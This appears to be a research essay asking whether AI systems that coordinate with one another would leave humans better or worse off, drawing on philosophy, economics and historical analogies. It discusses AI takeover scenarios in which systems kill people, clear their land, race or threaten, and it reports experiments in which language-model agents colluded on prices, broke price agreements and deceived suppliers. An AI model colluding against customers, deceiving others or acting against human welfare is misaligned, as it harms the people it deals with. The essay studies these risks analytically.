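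Hume also thinks the creatures could own nothing. They would keep their possessions only as long as we let them, and their only protection would be "our compassion and kindness". In the terms used here, the people in Hume's example give some weight to the creatures' welfare, but the creatures have neither standing nor entitlements.

Hume reaches this view because he believes rules of justice exist only where they are useful. People don't divide up the air, because there is enough for everyone, and they don't respect property in a shipwreck, because they would die if they did. He also thinks there would be no need for property or promises if everyone cared about others as much as about themselves, as members of a happy family nearly do.

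This last example suggests that humans would most need rights against AI systems when the systems care about them only slightly, because a slight concern will often lose out to something else. If the systems cared about people as much as about their own projects, people could manage without rights. But Hume's theory gives no rights to creatures who can't resist, however much their masters care about them.

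*Hume on Resentment* also concludes from the passage that weaker creatures have neither protection under the rules of justice nor influence on what those rules are. Society in Hume's sense includes only those who are roughly equal, and their interests help determine the conventions from which duties of justice arise. AI systems might have elaborate laws about promises and property and apply them scrupulously to one another, while humans appeared in those laws only as something that one system may not damage without another's consent.

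Hume did not think gentle usage was guaranteed in practice. He writes that Europeans' superiority over the native peoples of the Americas tempted them to see those peoples as they saw animals, and to abandon the restraints of humanity as well as justice. He is more hopeful about women. Men who stood together would be strong enough to keep women without property in any country, he argues, but women are commonly able to "break the confederacy" because individual men have ties to them. As in the coalition argument, the weaker side does not need to match the stronger side's strength if it can win over some of the stronger side's members.

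### Morality by agreement

The philosopher David Gauthier goes further than Hume in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argues that moral principles are principles of rational choice. Others will be willing to cooperate with someone who sticks to fair terms, so that person can expect to do better than someone who always grabs the most they can get. A rational person therefore has reason to be moral even if they don't care about anyone else.

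This argument covers only those with whom it is beneficial to cooperate. Gauthier accepts that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. He does require, roughly, that people who come to the bargain not make others worse off in order to improve their own position, but this rule binds only parties who mean to cooperate. Suppose that humans living on some land can do work worth 2 units to an AI system, and that the system would gain 3 units by clearing the land. The system then has no reason to cooperate with them and so, on this theory, no reason not to clear the land.

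Eggers argues in *Applied ethics* that Gauthier does not exclude people merely because they cannot sign a contract, such as small children or people in a coma, since the agreement is purely hypothetical and consists of what rational parties would agree to. If Eggers is right, humans would lose their place in the bargain because they had nothing to offer, even in a hypothetical meeting, and not merely because they could not read an AI system's code or keep up with its messages.

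Many people will take this as a reason to reject Gauthier's theory as an account of morality. Under the theory, two AI systems without feelings could owe each other strict duties because each is useful to the other, yet owe nothing to billions of people who can suffer. The theory is harder to dismiss as a prediction of how powerful and mostly selfish agents would behave, since it describes fairly well what A and B do in the three-party game.

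#### Nussbaum's reply

Martha Nussbaum rejects the whole approach in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), arguing that social contract theories confuse the question of who designs a society's principles with the question of whom they are designed for. If the people who make the contract make it for themselves, anyone too weak or dependent to take part gets attention only later, as a matter of charity. She considers how badly such theories serve people with disabilities, people in poor countries and animals.

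Her alternative begins with what a being needs to live with dignity. She lists ten capabilities that every person should have up to some threshold, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment. People are entitled to these whether or not anyone benefits from providing them. By this standard, an agreement that served only the AI systems would be unjust, even if only they were able to draft it. An agreement that protected humans but gave them no control over their environment would also be unjust, because that control is one of the ten capabilities.

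Nussbaum's argument is persuasive about what humans would be owed, but it can't show that they would receive it. She accepts that her approach requires a great deal of benevolence from people. AI systems that had learned to care about justice might act on her argument, but the premise that they care slightly about human welfare doesn't imply that they care about justice.

She does answer Hume's claim that the powerless could own nothing. A man with severe and permanent brain damage can own a house. He may be unable to defend it, to offer his neighbours anything for respecting it, or even to understand that it is his. His neighbours still can't take it, because a guardian can go to court for him and the court will stop them. Everyone who upholds his right could have an accident tomorrow and need the same protection. An AI system will never become human, so it doesn't have this reason to uphold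 humans' rights.

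## Can better coordination among AI systems leave humans worse off?

Better coordination among AI systems can help humans or hurt them, depending on what the systems would have done without it. In the ten-system example, coordination raised spending on humans from 100 units to 1,000, and humans gave up nothing for it. But those systems all cared about humans, and their agreement only ended free-riding. An agreement that ignores humans can hurt them. For example, AI systems could agree to shut down a service that one of them provides for people, or to stop competing for people's work. They could also help humans by agreeing not to fight a war that would kill everyone.

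### Buying out the system that cares

One of ten AI systems runs a reserve where people live well. Running the reserve takes 5 units of resources a year. The system values the reserve at 8 units a year, so it willingly provides all 5 itself. The other nine systems each lose 1 unit a year to the reserve, perhaps because it lies across a route they all use, so they would give up resources to be rid of it.

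If the systems act separately, the reserve stays open. The first system gains 3 units a year from it, so it would close the reserve only if paid at least that much. None of the nine would pay more than 1, and each would prefer that the others pay.

With perfect bargaining, the nine pool their money. Together they would pay up to 9 units, and the first system would accept anything above 3. The table shows what happens if the two sides agree on 6.

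| | With the reserve | After the buy-out |
|---|---|---|
| First system | 8 − 5 = 3 | 6 |
| Each of the other nine | −1 | −0.67 |
| All ten together | −6 | 0 |

All ten systems gain, but the people lose their home. A clear route was a public good for nine of the systems, and the people had been safe because each of the nine tried to free-ride instead of contributing to it.

The ten valuations of the reserve add up to −1, so its efficient level would be zero even if running it took no resources. The people who live there could try to outbid the nine, but they would have to add at least 6 units a year to make the reserve worthwhile for the group.

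The first system might refuse to sell at any price the nine could pay if it thought selling people's homes was wrong. But a slight concern for human welfare is no reason to expect that.

In his comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano points out that sparing people takes so few resources that even a tiny preference for or against people could decide the outcome. Anyone who relies on AI systems being slightly kind therefore has to consider that they might slightly dislike people instead. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, thinks AI systems are unlikely to want people dead for its own sake, partly because a system that reflected on its values would probably end up caring about something less specific than the humans who happen to be alive. A system can also have a negative valuation of people without disliking them, as the blocked route shows.

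By the same arithmetic, coordination can protect humans from a single hostile system. For example, one system might gain 2 units by clearing a town, while each of the other nine would lose 1. Without coordination, it clears the town, because none of the others will give up the 2 units needed to stop it. If they coordinate, the nine together give it between 2 and 9 units to leave the town standing.

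Without an agreement, a single unusually kind or unusually hostile system can decide what happens to people. Under a perfect agreement, the outcome depends on the total of all the systems' valuations. Humans should therefore want coordination if most of the systems care about them and a few are dangerous, but not if they depend on one kind system that the others find inconvenient.

### When rivals stop bidding

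Sellers do better when buyers compete. Suppose a day of human work is worth 10 units to each of two AI systems, and people are willing to do it for 2. If system A offers 3 units, system B can offer 4, and the bidding continues until the wage is close to 10. If the systems instead agree that only A will bid and that they will share the savings, A can offer just over 2. The same work gets done, but nearly 8 units a day go to the systems instead of the workers. If the systems care slightly about people, they may give some of this back, but with a weight of 0.001 on human welfare, that would be about 0.008 units.

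People could also sell their votes or their support. An AI system that needs human allies against a rival has a reason to treat them well. Greenblatt suggests that killing fewer people might help an AI system keep human allies during a transitional period. This reason to treat people well disappears once the rivals agree how to divide power.

This loss is limited to what people had to sell, which is little once machines can replace them.

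### Experiments with AI sellers

Most of the evidence on whether AI systems stop competing comes from simulated markets in which they sell to customers. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. It could leave notes for itself but couldn't message its rival. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention collusion or that the rival was also a computer.

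Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither firm could earn more by changing its own price alone, was about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would have charged 1.92.

The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. The first reminded the agent that pricing below its competitor usually sells more, and prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds. The second told the agent not to undermine profitability. Prices were then even higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the two firms' combined profits came close to the maximum possible. When the researchers repeated the second version in February 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79.

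To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers rewound the runs to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a warning against price wars. On average, the agent then set a price 0.039 higher than it originally had. Notes that recommended undercutting the rival lowered the price by about as much. Concern about price wars therefore seems to partly explain the high prices, though any one note had only a small effect.

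They also ran an auction, which is closer to the case of human labour because the AI agents were the buyers. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item that was worth the same to both, so competition should have pushed their bids up to its full value. When the agents were told that higher bids win more often, they bid nearly the full value and made an average profit of 0.6% of it. When they were told that lower bids mean lower payments, they often bid well below the full value and made 11.5%. The extra profit would have come from the seller, and the one sentence in the instructions that led to it didn't mention cooperation.

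Other researchers have found high prices in different markets. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce, and average prices in three experiments ended up 12% to 32% above the competitive level. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market between them without being told to. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that collusion became more stable when the researchers refined the agents' instructions to raise profits, and that it carried over to markets the agents had not seen.

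#### How easily does the collusion break down?

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied the number of sellers and how alike they were.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
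| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |

An agent is patient here if it is instructed to maximise profit over a long period. Differences in patience or data weakened collusion, but differences in model size did not. When a larger model competed with a smaller one, the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Prices ended 21% above the competitive level.

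Customers in this experiment were nearly safe with five sellers. But the agents couldn't sign contracts and had to infer from past prices what the others would do. If AI systems could make binding agreements, five or even fifty of them would agree on the monopoly price. If we assume AI systems coordinate perfectly, we can't also rely on large numbers of them to keep them competing.

High prices don't always mean the sellers are cooperating. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, note that a cartel lasts only if its members punish cheating. To test for such punishment, they copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compared the rival's next moves in the two versions. Only one of nine pricing agents that ran on instructions alone punished the cut. Others charged high prices for reasons unrelated to the rival, such as a habit that depended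 on the unit of currency.

Tran and Yu also trained small models by rewarding profit. Some learned to keep prices high because a rival had punished them for cutting, but did nothing when another seller cut. Others, trained against a rival that cheated, learned to match its cuts, and in four of nine training runs this made cheating unprofitable. When each kind played against copies of itself, both earned the same cartel profits. Customers would pay the same either way, but only the second kind could keep prices high when a rival cheated.

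In another simulation, AI agents that could write to each other agreed on prices and then broke the agreements. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had three models run neighbouring vending machines on an imaginary San Francisco street. According to *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine*, a news article, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for a drink and immediately charged $2.14 itself. Over the whole simulation, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 price agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke 2 and Kimi K3 broke 1. The business site Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six runs. The models complained to a simulated management, which never intervened. The models knew that they were in a simulation, so they might behave differently in a real shop. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026),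 three newer models did not collude, but all of them deceived their suppliers.

These experiments show that current models sometimes keep prices high without anyone asking them to, and that they often fail to keep their agreements. Customers benefit from that failure. The imaginary tourists, for example, would have paid more for their drinks if the three models had kept to their agreement.

### Lobbying a government that cares a little

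AI systems might also use an agreement to influence a government that people still depend on. The economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman model this kind of influence in *Protection for Sale* (1994), their paper on why some industries get tariffs against foreign competitors.

In their model, a government cares about two things: the contributions it receives from lobbies and the welfare of the whole population. Each lobby tells the government how much it would contribute under each possible policy. Write g for the weight that the government puts on a unit of general welfare, where a unit of contributions has a weight of 1. In the outcome that Grossman and Helpman focus on, a policy that is worth one more unit to a lobby brings in one more unit of contributions, and the government chooses the policy with the highest value of

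(1 + g) × welfare of organised groups + g × welfare of everyone else.

Members of lobbies influence the government both through their contributions and as part of the population. Everyone else counts only to the extent that the government cares about the population's welfare. If every citizen belongs to a lobby, the government gives everyone equal weight and the result is free trade, just as it would be without lobbying. If only some industries are organised, they get protection, and the unorganised industries can end up worse off than under free trade, because the lobbies also want low prices for the things they buy.

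Suppose ten AI systems would each gain 1 unit from a law letting them build on farmland, while the people who live off that land would lose 40 units in total. Society as a whole would lose 30 units, which a government with a g of 0.25 counts as a loss of 7.5. The government would therefore reject the law without contributions, and would want at least 7.5 units in contributions to pass it.

No single system will pay 7.5 units for a law that is worth 1 unit to it. If the ten systems act separately, each leaves the lobbying to the others and the farms survive. Once they can bind one another to contribute, they can offer up to 10 units together, and the law passes. If the farmers were organised too, they would offer more to stop the law than the systems could offer to pass it.

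In this model, the lobbies and the government bargain perfectly, so the policy is efficient for them. The farmers lose because they aren't part of the bargaining. The government's g protects them just as a system's α protects humans, but a g of 0.25 isn't enough. A government with a g of 10 would pass the law only if the farmers lost less than 11 units, so people whose government cares a lot about them have much less to fear from organised AI systems.

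### Wars and races that an agreement would end

In the cases above where humans lost, they had been benefiting from the systems' failure to cooperate, but such failures could also harm them. Christiano thinks that an AI takeover is reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, and that the most likely reason for humanity to die afterwards is conflict between powerful AI systems. A delay of a few days hardly changes the total resources the systems can reach, but a system that gets a few days ahead of its rivals may end up with a much larger share. During a war, a system may therefore take resources from people or build industry so fast that people can't survive it, even if it would rather they lived.

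Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he suspects that a single AI system could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, that system may have no rivals left to make an agreement with, and what happens to humans would depend on its goals.

Greenblatt gives an uncoordinated industrial race as one reason why AI systems' small concern for people might not save them. He adds that a race can happen even if only some systems want to expand fast, because they will do so unless the others reach an agreement with them or fight them. He also thinks that if there are many rogue AI systems, it is more likely that one of them would benefit from killing a very large number of people, for example with a pandemic.

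An example with invented numbers shows why a race matters so much. Ten AI systems each control a territory where people live, and each can spare its people by building more slowly. If one slows down while its rivals race ahead, they reach distant resources first, and it ends up with 5% less than it would have had. Its rivals gain almost everything it loses. If all ten slow down together, none gets ahead, and each loses only the billionth of its resources that drifts out of reach during the delay.

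| The most a system would give up to spare its people, as a share of its resources | Race | Binding agreement |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5% | People live | People live |
| Between a billionth and 5% | People die | People live |
| Less than a billionth | People die | People die |

A system willing to give up at most a millionth of its resources to spare people won't slow down alone, because that would take 5% of them, which is 50,000 times its limit. Under the agreement, sparing people takes only a billionth of its resources. The system gives up more than it would in the race, but only because sparing people now takes so much less.

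The middle row covers a fifty-million-fold range of α, and under the same rough assumption about α as before, the chance of falling within it is 50%. When free-riding was the only obstacle, coordination among twenty systems mattered only if α fell within a twentyfold range, which had about an 11% chance. Ending a race could therefore matter much more for people's survival than ending free-riding.

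The agreement has to be binding, because each system would gain by racing while the other nine waited. The same problem arose with the vending machines, when GPT-5.6 Sol undercut a price it had just proposed. Tourists get cheaper drinks when a price agreement fails, but people could die if the systems broke an agreement to slow down.

Peace among AI systems doesn't protect people if the systems care about them too little. In the bottom row, the systems would have no reason to slow down for people's sake. They might still agree not to fight each other, and then coordinate to clear the land for their factories.

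### Worse off than what?

To find out whether an agreement among AI systems is good for humans, we should compare it with what the systems would do without it, which can be hard to know. Suppose the two systems that want human labour sign a contract that rules out war between them and also fixes the wage at 2 units a day. Without the contract, they might compete peacefully and pay people 10 units a day, or they might go to war and kill everyone.

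Let p be the chance of war without the contract. Death is much worse than earning nothing. If we count it as a loss of 90 units a day, people can expect 10 − 100p units a day without the contract, so they are better off with it whenever p is above 8%. If we count death as a wage of zero, they can expect 10(1 − p), and the contract is better for them only if p is above 80%.

Economists who study pricing algorithms worry about AI systems that cooperate, while Christiano and Greenblatt worry about AI systems that don't. Both can be right about the case they have in mind, and their different comparisons may explain why their worries differ. The economists compare a cartel with a working market, whereas Christiano and Greenblatt compare an agreement with a war or a race.

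Threats make the comparison harder. An AI system with no interest in people could threaten to kill them unless a system that cares about them makes concessions. Greenblatt mentions threats as one possible reason for AI systems to harm people. A deal looks better for humans than the threat being carried out, but the threat was worth making only because the two systems could bargain. We should therefore compare the deal with what the first system would have done if it had never expected concessions, and it might well have left people alone.

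A contract can also help people with one clause and hurt them with another. If the two systems ruled out war but kept bidding for people's labour, people would live in peace and earn 10 units a day, which is their best outcome. But the systems can share nearly 8 units a day by also fixing the wage, and people have no say in that clause.

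## What happens when others bargain over those who have no say?

People often make binding decisions about others who have no say in them. European voters and farmers decide how hens live, and taxpayers in rich countries decide how much money goes to poor countries. These cases show how much outsiders have received from groups that can hold their own members to a decision.

If the outsiders got little, each insider may have left it to the others to contribute, or the insiders as a group may not have wanted to give more. Most real cases involve both. Taxes and enforced laws come closest to solving the first problem, free-riding, because they make everyone they cover contribute. When a group that can tax and enforce laws still gives little, the more likely reason is that its members, or whoever has influence over them, don't want to give more.

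### The poor as a public good for the rich

Hochman and Rodgers (1969), in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*, treat the incomes of the poor as a public good among the rich. In their simplest example, Mutt has $10,000 a year, Jeff has $3,000, and Mutt would like Jeff to have more. As long as Mutt values another dollar for Jeff more than a dollar spent on himself, both gain if he gives Jeff a dollar. When there are many rich people, they would free-ride on one another's giving, so they vote to tax themselves. The paper assumes that this works perfectly, much as we assume that AI systems coordinate perfectly.

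Jeff would always accept more, so the size of the transfer is "entirely a matter of Mutt's volition". If Mutt always values a dollar for Jeff at less than a dollar for himself, the efficient transfer is zero.

The paper also describes a community of five people, each of whom gives each poorer member 5% of the difference between their incomes. The last column below shows what would happen if they cared less and gave 0.5%.

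| Income | Net gain or loss if people give 5% | If people give 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | +$500 | +$50 |
| $2,000 | +$250 | +$25 |
| $3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $4,000 | −$250 | −$25 |
| $5,000 | −$500 | −$50 |

Both columns are efficient, given what the people in them want. The poorest person needs the same amount in each, but gets ten times as much in the first because the neighbours are more generous.

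The result also depends on who starts with the money. If Mutt gives Jeff 5% of the difference between them, he hands over $350 and keeps $9,650. If Jeff had started with the $10,000 and had the same tastes, he would have ended up with the $9,650. Both outcomes are efficient under the theory, which gives no basis for deciding which man should be rich. Hochman and Rodgers accept that readers may feel the efficient amount is not "enough", and they don't claim that society should follow only this rule. According to *The Hardest of All the Problems*, a history of the theory, the economist James Buchanan at first argued for even more redistribution along these lines but had largely rejected the approach by the mid-1970s.

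Hochman and Rodgers compared their theory with American taxes and public spending in 1960 and found that the poorest families did worse than it predicts. Families with incomes under $2,000 had an average net gain of about $441, compared with about $1,110 for those with $2,000 to $2,999. The estimates may be wrong, or private charity may have reached more of the very poor, many of whom lived in the countryside. But Hochman and Rodgers also suggest that the poorest had almost no political power, so politicians gave their welfare less weight. In that case, taxes had overcome free-riding, but much of the money went to people who had some influence of their own.

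### Hens and the people who care about them

Cowen (2006), in *Market failure for the treatment of animals*, counts only what humans would pay and still concludes that people treat animals worse than is efficient. His model has one sector that treats animals well and one that treats them badly. Bad treatment distresses animal lovers, but that distress doesn't fall on producers, so too many animals end up in the worse sector. Cowen would tax that sector and subsidise the better one, which would also reduce free-riding among animal lovers.

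Animals with something to offer may do better. Marginal Revolution's *Does trade with animals remedy market failure?* (2005) suggests that a farmer who expects affection from an animal has a reason to keep it as a pet. The animal doesn't have to understand the deal if it is loyal by disposition. Hens probably don't benefit in this way, since they aren't known for loyalty and farmers get their eggs without it.

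A law can bind every farmer and shopper at once. Since 2012, EU law has required cages for laying hens to have features such as a nest and a perch, and at least 750 square centimetres per hen, slightly more than a sheet of A4 paper. About 135.2 million hens, or 34.5% of the EU's flock, lived in these cages in 2025, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages*. Animal-welfare groups put the total number of caged farm animals, including pigs, rabbits and other species, at around 300 million a year, according to tportal's Croatian news report *Povijesna presuda u EU-u*.

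About 1.4 million people signed a citizens' initiative called End the Cage Age, and in June 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, announced that it would propose a ban by the end of 2023. It missed that date and did not set another. The campaigners sued and won. On 25 November 2026, the General Court of the European Union ruled that the Commission had broken its duty to give a new timeline, according to the court's press release, *European citizens’ initiative ‘End the Cage Age’* (2026).

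The ruling, which the Commission can still appeal, doesn't require a ban. The Commission must give a timeline only while it intends to act, so it could end that duty by changing its mind. The hens had no standing in the case, and the court's reasons concern people. Without a timeline, citizens can't take part in the debate and the European Parliament can't check on progress.

The Commission is due to propose new rules for laying hens on 9 December 2026. FarmingUK describes a leaked draft that would give existing cage producers 12 years to convert, so some hens could remain in cages until 2040. The British government has proposed January 2032 for its own phase-out. Food Ingredients First's *EU Livestock Strategy revives cage-free farming push as Brussels targets protein security* reports that a proposal on pigs should follow in 2027. Proposals for rabbits, ducks, geese and quail have no date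 yet.

The Commission provisionally estimates that the reforms would raise production costs by about 0.3 euro cents per egg, including 0.1 cents for ending the killing of male chicks. At the remaining 0.2 cents per egg, someone who eats 200 eggs a year would pay about 40 cents a year to get hens out of cages. Many Europeans would probably pay that if everyone else did too. If so, neither free-riding nor shoppers' low concern for hens fully explains why the hens may have to wait until 2040. Egg producers would have to pay for new buildings, and they are far better organised than egg eaters, so the kind of lobbying that Grossman and Helpman describe may have contributed to the delay.

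The hens will also get what people choose to give them. A cage-free barn lets a hen walk about and stretch her wings, but the farmer will still send her to slaughter when she lays fewer eggs.

#### Should the hens count directly?

Economists disagree about whether to count an animal's own welfare. Cowen leaves it out. *The Yayflies Conclusion*, a World Bank blog post, discusses a levy proposed by Romain Espinosa and Nicolas Treich, who object that the price of meat doesn't reflect what the animals experience. The title refers to insects in a novel that feel only euphoria for the few hours they live. If animals' feelings count, breeding huge numbers of these insects would seem to be a huge benefit, which many people find hard to accept.

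*Animal welfare economics* (2011) raises the problem of double-counting. Suppose a shopper would pay €1 for a better barn because it makes a hen happier. If we add the hen's happiness to the shopper's €1, we may be counting one improvement twice. That is a reason to drop one of the valuations, but it doesn't tell us which. Bergstrom's argument about benevolent societies implies that we should drop the shopper's and keep the hen's.

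### Foreign aid

Governments pay for foreign aid out of taxes, so taxpayers in the same country can't free-ride on each other. But countries can still free-ride on other countries, because nobody enforces the United Nations target that rich countries give 0.7% of their national income as aid.

The main donor countries together give much less than the target of 0.7% of national income, and only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark met it in 2025. OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) puts total aid from these donors at $174.3 billion, or 0.26% of their combined national income. Aid at 0.7% would have been about $470 billion. The OECD (2026) figure for 2024 was $215.1 billion, or 0.34%. The fall from 2024 to 2025 was 23.1% in real terms, the largest on record, and the OECD expects a further fall of 5.8% in 2026.

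The target is political, and estimates of need are much higher. In 2025, governments meeting in Seville estimated the shortfall in development finance at about $4 trillion a year, 23 times what donors gave. Nobody expects aid alone to fill that gap, because it includes investment that private companies and developing countries themselves could make.

Free-riding between countries seems a poor explanation for most of the shortfall. In the standard model of voluntary giving, the richest giver provides most of the total and small ones give little or nothing, but the four countries that met the target all have small economies. The model also predicts that when one giver cuts back, others will partly make up for it. In 2025 the United States cut its aid by 56.9%, and 25 of the other 33 donors cut theirs too. Their budgets were under pressure, so this isn't a clean test of the model. Still, it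 seems more likely that each country gives what its own politics will support, without much regard to the total.

Donors also decide who benefits. They spent about $23 billion of the aid, or 13.2%, on refugees inside their own countries. Including aid from EU institutions, Ukraine received $44.9 billion, while all the least developed countries together received $28.1 billion. Ukraine needs the aid, but its defence also matters to the safety of its European donors.

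### The Berlin Conference

Some people who expect AI systems to cooperate with one another compare them to the European colonial powers, which often fought each other but divided up most of Africa without a major war among themselves. An African ruler would have been badly mistaken to expect the rules that kept the peace between Europeans to protect his people too.

Fourteen governments, none of them from sub-Saharan Africa, met in Berlin from November 1884 to February 1885. They agreed on free trade in the Congo basin and on rules for claiming new stretches of African coast. In Article 6 of the final treaty, they promised to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes", to improve their moral and material well-being, and to help suppress slavery.

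Around the same time, the powers recognised an association controlled by King Leopold II of Belgium as the government of what became the Congo Free State. His administration claimed all the land that villagers weren't visibly using and forced people to collect wild rubber. Soldiers took hostages, burned villages and cut off hands. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, so historians' estimates of its decline range from around a million people to ten million or more. Disease and hunger caused many of the deaths. Leopold kept the territory until 1908, when the Belgian state took it over after an international campaign.

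Article 6 gave the people of the Congo a promise with no inspectors or penalties to enforce it. Free-riding is part of the reason. Any government that confronted Leopold would have had to face the diplomatic consequences alone, and when Britain asked the other signatories in 1903 to consider whether he had broken the treaty, it got very little response. But governments that cared a great deal about Congolese lives could have insisted on inspectors in 1885, when they were all negotiating together.

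The conference fell short of perfect cooperation, since Leopold broke even the promise of free trade, which the other governments had made for their own benefit. Perfect enforcement would have helped the Congolese, because the treaty contained a promise to protect them. It is less clear how much, since the signatories would have decided what counted as improving Africans' well-being, and several of them used forced labour in their own colonies.

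### Britain against the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade shows that a powerful country can give up a great deal for people who have no say in its decisions. In 1807, when British ships were carrying about half of the slaves taken across the Atlantic, Parliament banned the trade. Over the next sixty years, Britain bribed, pressured and sometimes attacked other countries to make them stop too. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that the campaign cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year and that some 5,000 Britons died in it. By comparison, between 1975 and 1996 rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of national income a year in aid that recipients did not have to spend on the donor's goods.

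Very little of the 1.8% was spending on the campaign itself. Diplomacy, courts and naval patrols accounted for 0.05%, and compensation to slave owners for 0.09%. Most of the rest was lost trade and higher sugar prices. The items in the paper's table add up to 1.95%, and the difference matches the entry for lost exports to West Africa, which may overlap with another item. AI systems that spared humans would also mostly be giving up gains, so the case is relevant to them even if giving up the profits of a crime is hardly generous.

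Britain worked to suppress the Atlantic slave trade despite free-riding by other countries, paying almost the entire cost while its rivals took over the trade. Slavers carried an average of 525,000 people per decade across the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850, often escaping patrols by sailing under another country's flag. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain's direct efforts with about 80% of the trade's eventual elimination. Martinez gives more credit to international treaties and the courts that enforced them in *Slave Trade on Trial*.

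Kaufmann and Pape even suggest that cooperation might have weakened Britain's resolve. When countries share a burden, each one asks whether it is bearing more than its share. Because Britain acted alone, the campaign became a matter of national pride. This is a reason to doubt the hopeful inference, which assumes that the willingness to bear a burden already exists and that coordination only makes it possible to act on it.

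The antislavery campaign's core supporters were few but cared intensely. The three largest Protestant groups outside the Church of England made up about 3.5% of adults in 1807 and 6% by the mid-1830s. At several points they held the balance between the two main parties, and after helping the Whigs win in 1832 they could demand that Parliament free the slaves in Britain's colonies. Conviction also seems to have decided later votes. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes research by Gwee and Tan, who studied attempts to end the naval patrols and found that ideology was the main factor behind support for keeping them.

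The British abolitionists' motives had less to do with Africans than we might expect. According to Kaufmann and Pape, many saw slavery as one of several connected evils for which God would punish England, and their programme was closer to cultural imperialism than to concern for what others wanted. When Parliament abolished slavery in the colonies in 1833, it set aside £20 million for the owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved, most of whom had to keep working for the same masters as "apprentices" until 1838. The law had treated the slaves as property, so Parliament bought their freedom from their owners.

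### Where the parallels with AI systems fail

The rich have reasons for helping the poor that would not apply to AI systems helping humans. Taxpayers may want protection in case their own incomes collapse, a motive Hochman and Rodgers mention but leave out of their model. The poor can also vote and strike. Actual welfare spending is therefore probably higher than what the rich would give out of concern alone.

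Farming is a bad guide for a different reason. People keep hens in cages because they want cheap eggs, whereas advanced AI systems may have no use for anything humans produce. That would remove one motive for mistreating people and one for keeping them alive. Humans can also say what they want, and AI systems learn from what humans write. Christiano hopes that AI systems might pick up some human kindness, whereas hens had no part in forming our values.

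The figures for foreign aid are less worrying for humans than they look, because if AI systems gave people 0.26% of all resources, that would be 2.6 million times Greenblatt's upper estimate of what it would take to preserve Earth. But people in poor countries have land, jobs and governments of their own, and most would survive if aid stopped, whereas humans who owned almost nothing would have only what the AI systems chose to give them.

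Leopold needed the Congolese to collect his rubber, but AI systems with robots would not need forced labour. The campaign that ended his rule also relied on missionaries who photographed the victims and European voters horrified by the pictures. If AI systems held all the power, humans would need some of those systems to object when humans were mistreated, as those voters did for the Congolese.

Unlike Hume's creatures, the enslaved people in Britain's colonies could make their resentment felt. Tens of thousands rose up in Jamaica in 1831, which helped convince Parliament that slavery could not last. Their allies in Britain also had an advantage that a caring minority of AI systems might lack, because 6% of the population can decide a close vote. Under the efficient agreements described earlier, each system's concern counts only in proportion to its bargaining power. If systems with 6% of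 the bargaining power cared about humans and the rest didn't, the caring ones would need to put a weight of 0.3 on human welfare, or nearly a third of their resources, for humans to get the 1.8% that Britain gave up.

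## What would give humans a say?

Three things determine what humans get from an agreement among AI systems: how much the systems value human welfare, whether the agreement needs humans' consent, and what humans would have without an agreement. Giving humans more of a say requires changing at least one of these. People could send AI delegates to bargain for them. Governments could give AI systems legal rights, so that they have something to lose from a conflict with people. Humans could make deals now, while they still control things that AI systems need. Or developers could build AI systems that look for terms that people outside the negotiation would accept.

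### AI delegates

An ideal delegate is an AI system that bargains for a person and whose only goals are that person's. The AI policy researcher Séb Krier and, separately, Peyman Shahidi and colleagues (2025) have suggested that personal AI agents could make bargaining much cheaper. For example, ten thousand people who live under a flight path can't each negotiate with the airport, but their agents might do it overnight.

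AI delegates would remove several of the handicaps that humans have among AI systems. A delegate could keep up with the other systems' messages and let them inspect its code. A faithful delegate would also bargain for what its person values, so human welfare would no longer depend only on how much other AI systems care about it.

But a delegate can offer only what its person owns. The humans who wanted the habitat had only 5 units, so a delegate couldn't have secured it for them either.

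Delegates make humans a party to the bargain, but how much this helps humans depends on the resources the delegates control. In the ten-system example, a delegate with 5 units would achieve almost nothing. The ten coordinated systems want humans to have 1,000 units in total and don't mind who provides them. If the delegate spends 5 units on humans, the systems cut their own gift by 4.995, and humans end up with 1,000.005. But if one of the ten systems were a faithful delegate, it would spend all of its 100,000 units on humans, a hundred times what the ten would have given together.

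#### How well do AI agents represent people?

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game used to study AI bargaining. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has private values for the other colours, between $0.10 and $1. If a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, both gain when the first trades it to the second for a green one. The players take turns proposing trades, and the game ends after nine proposals.

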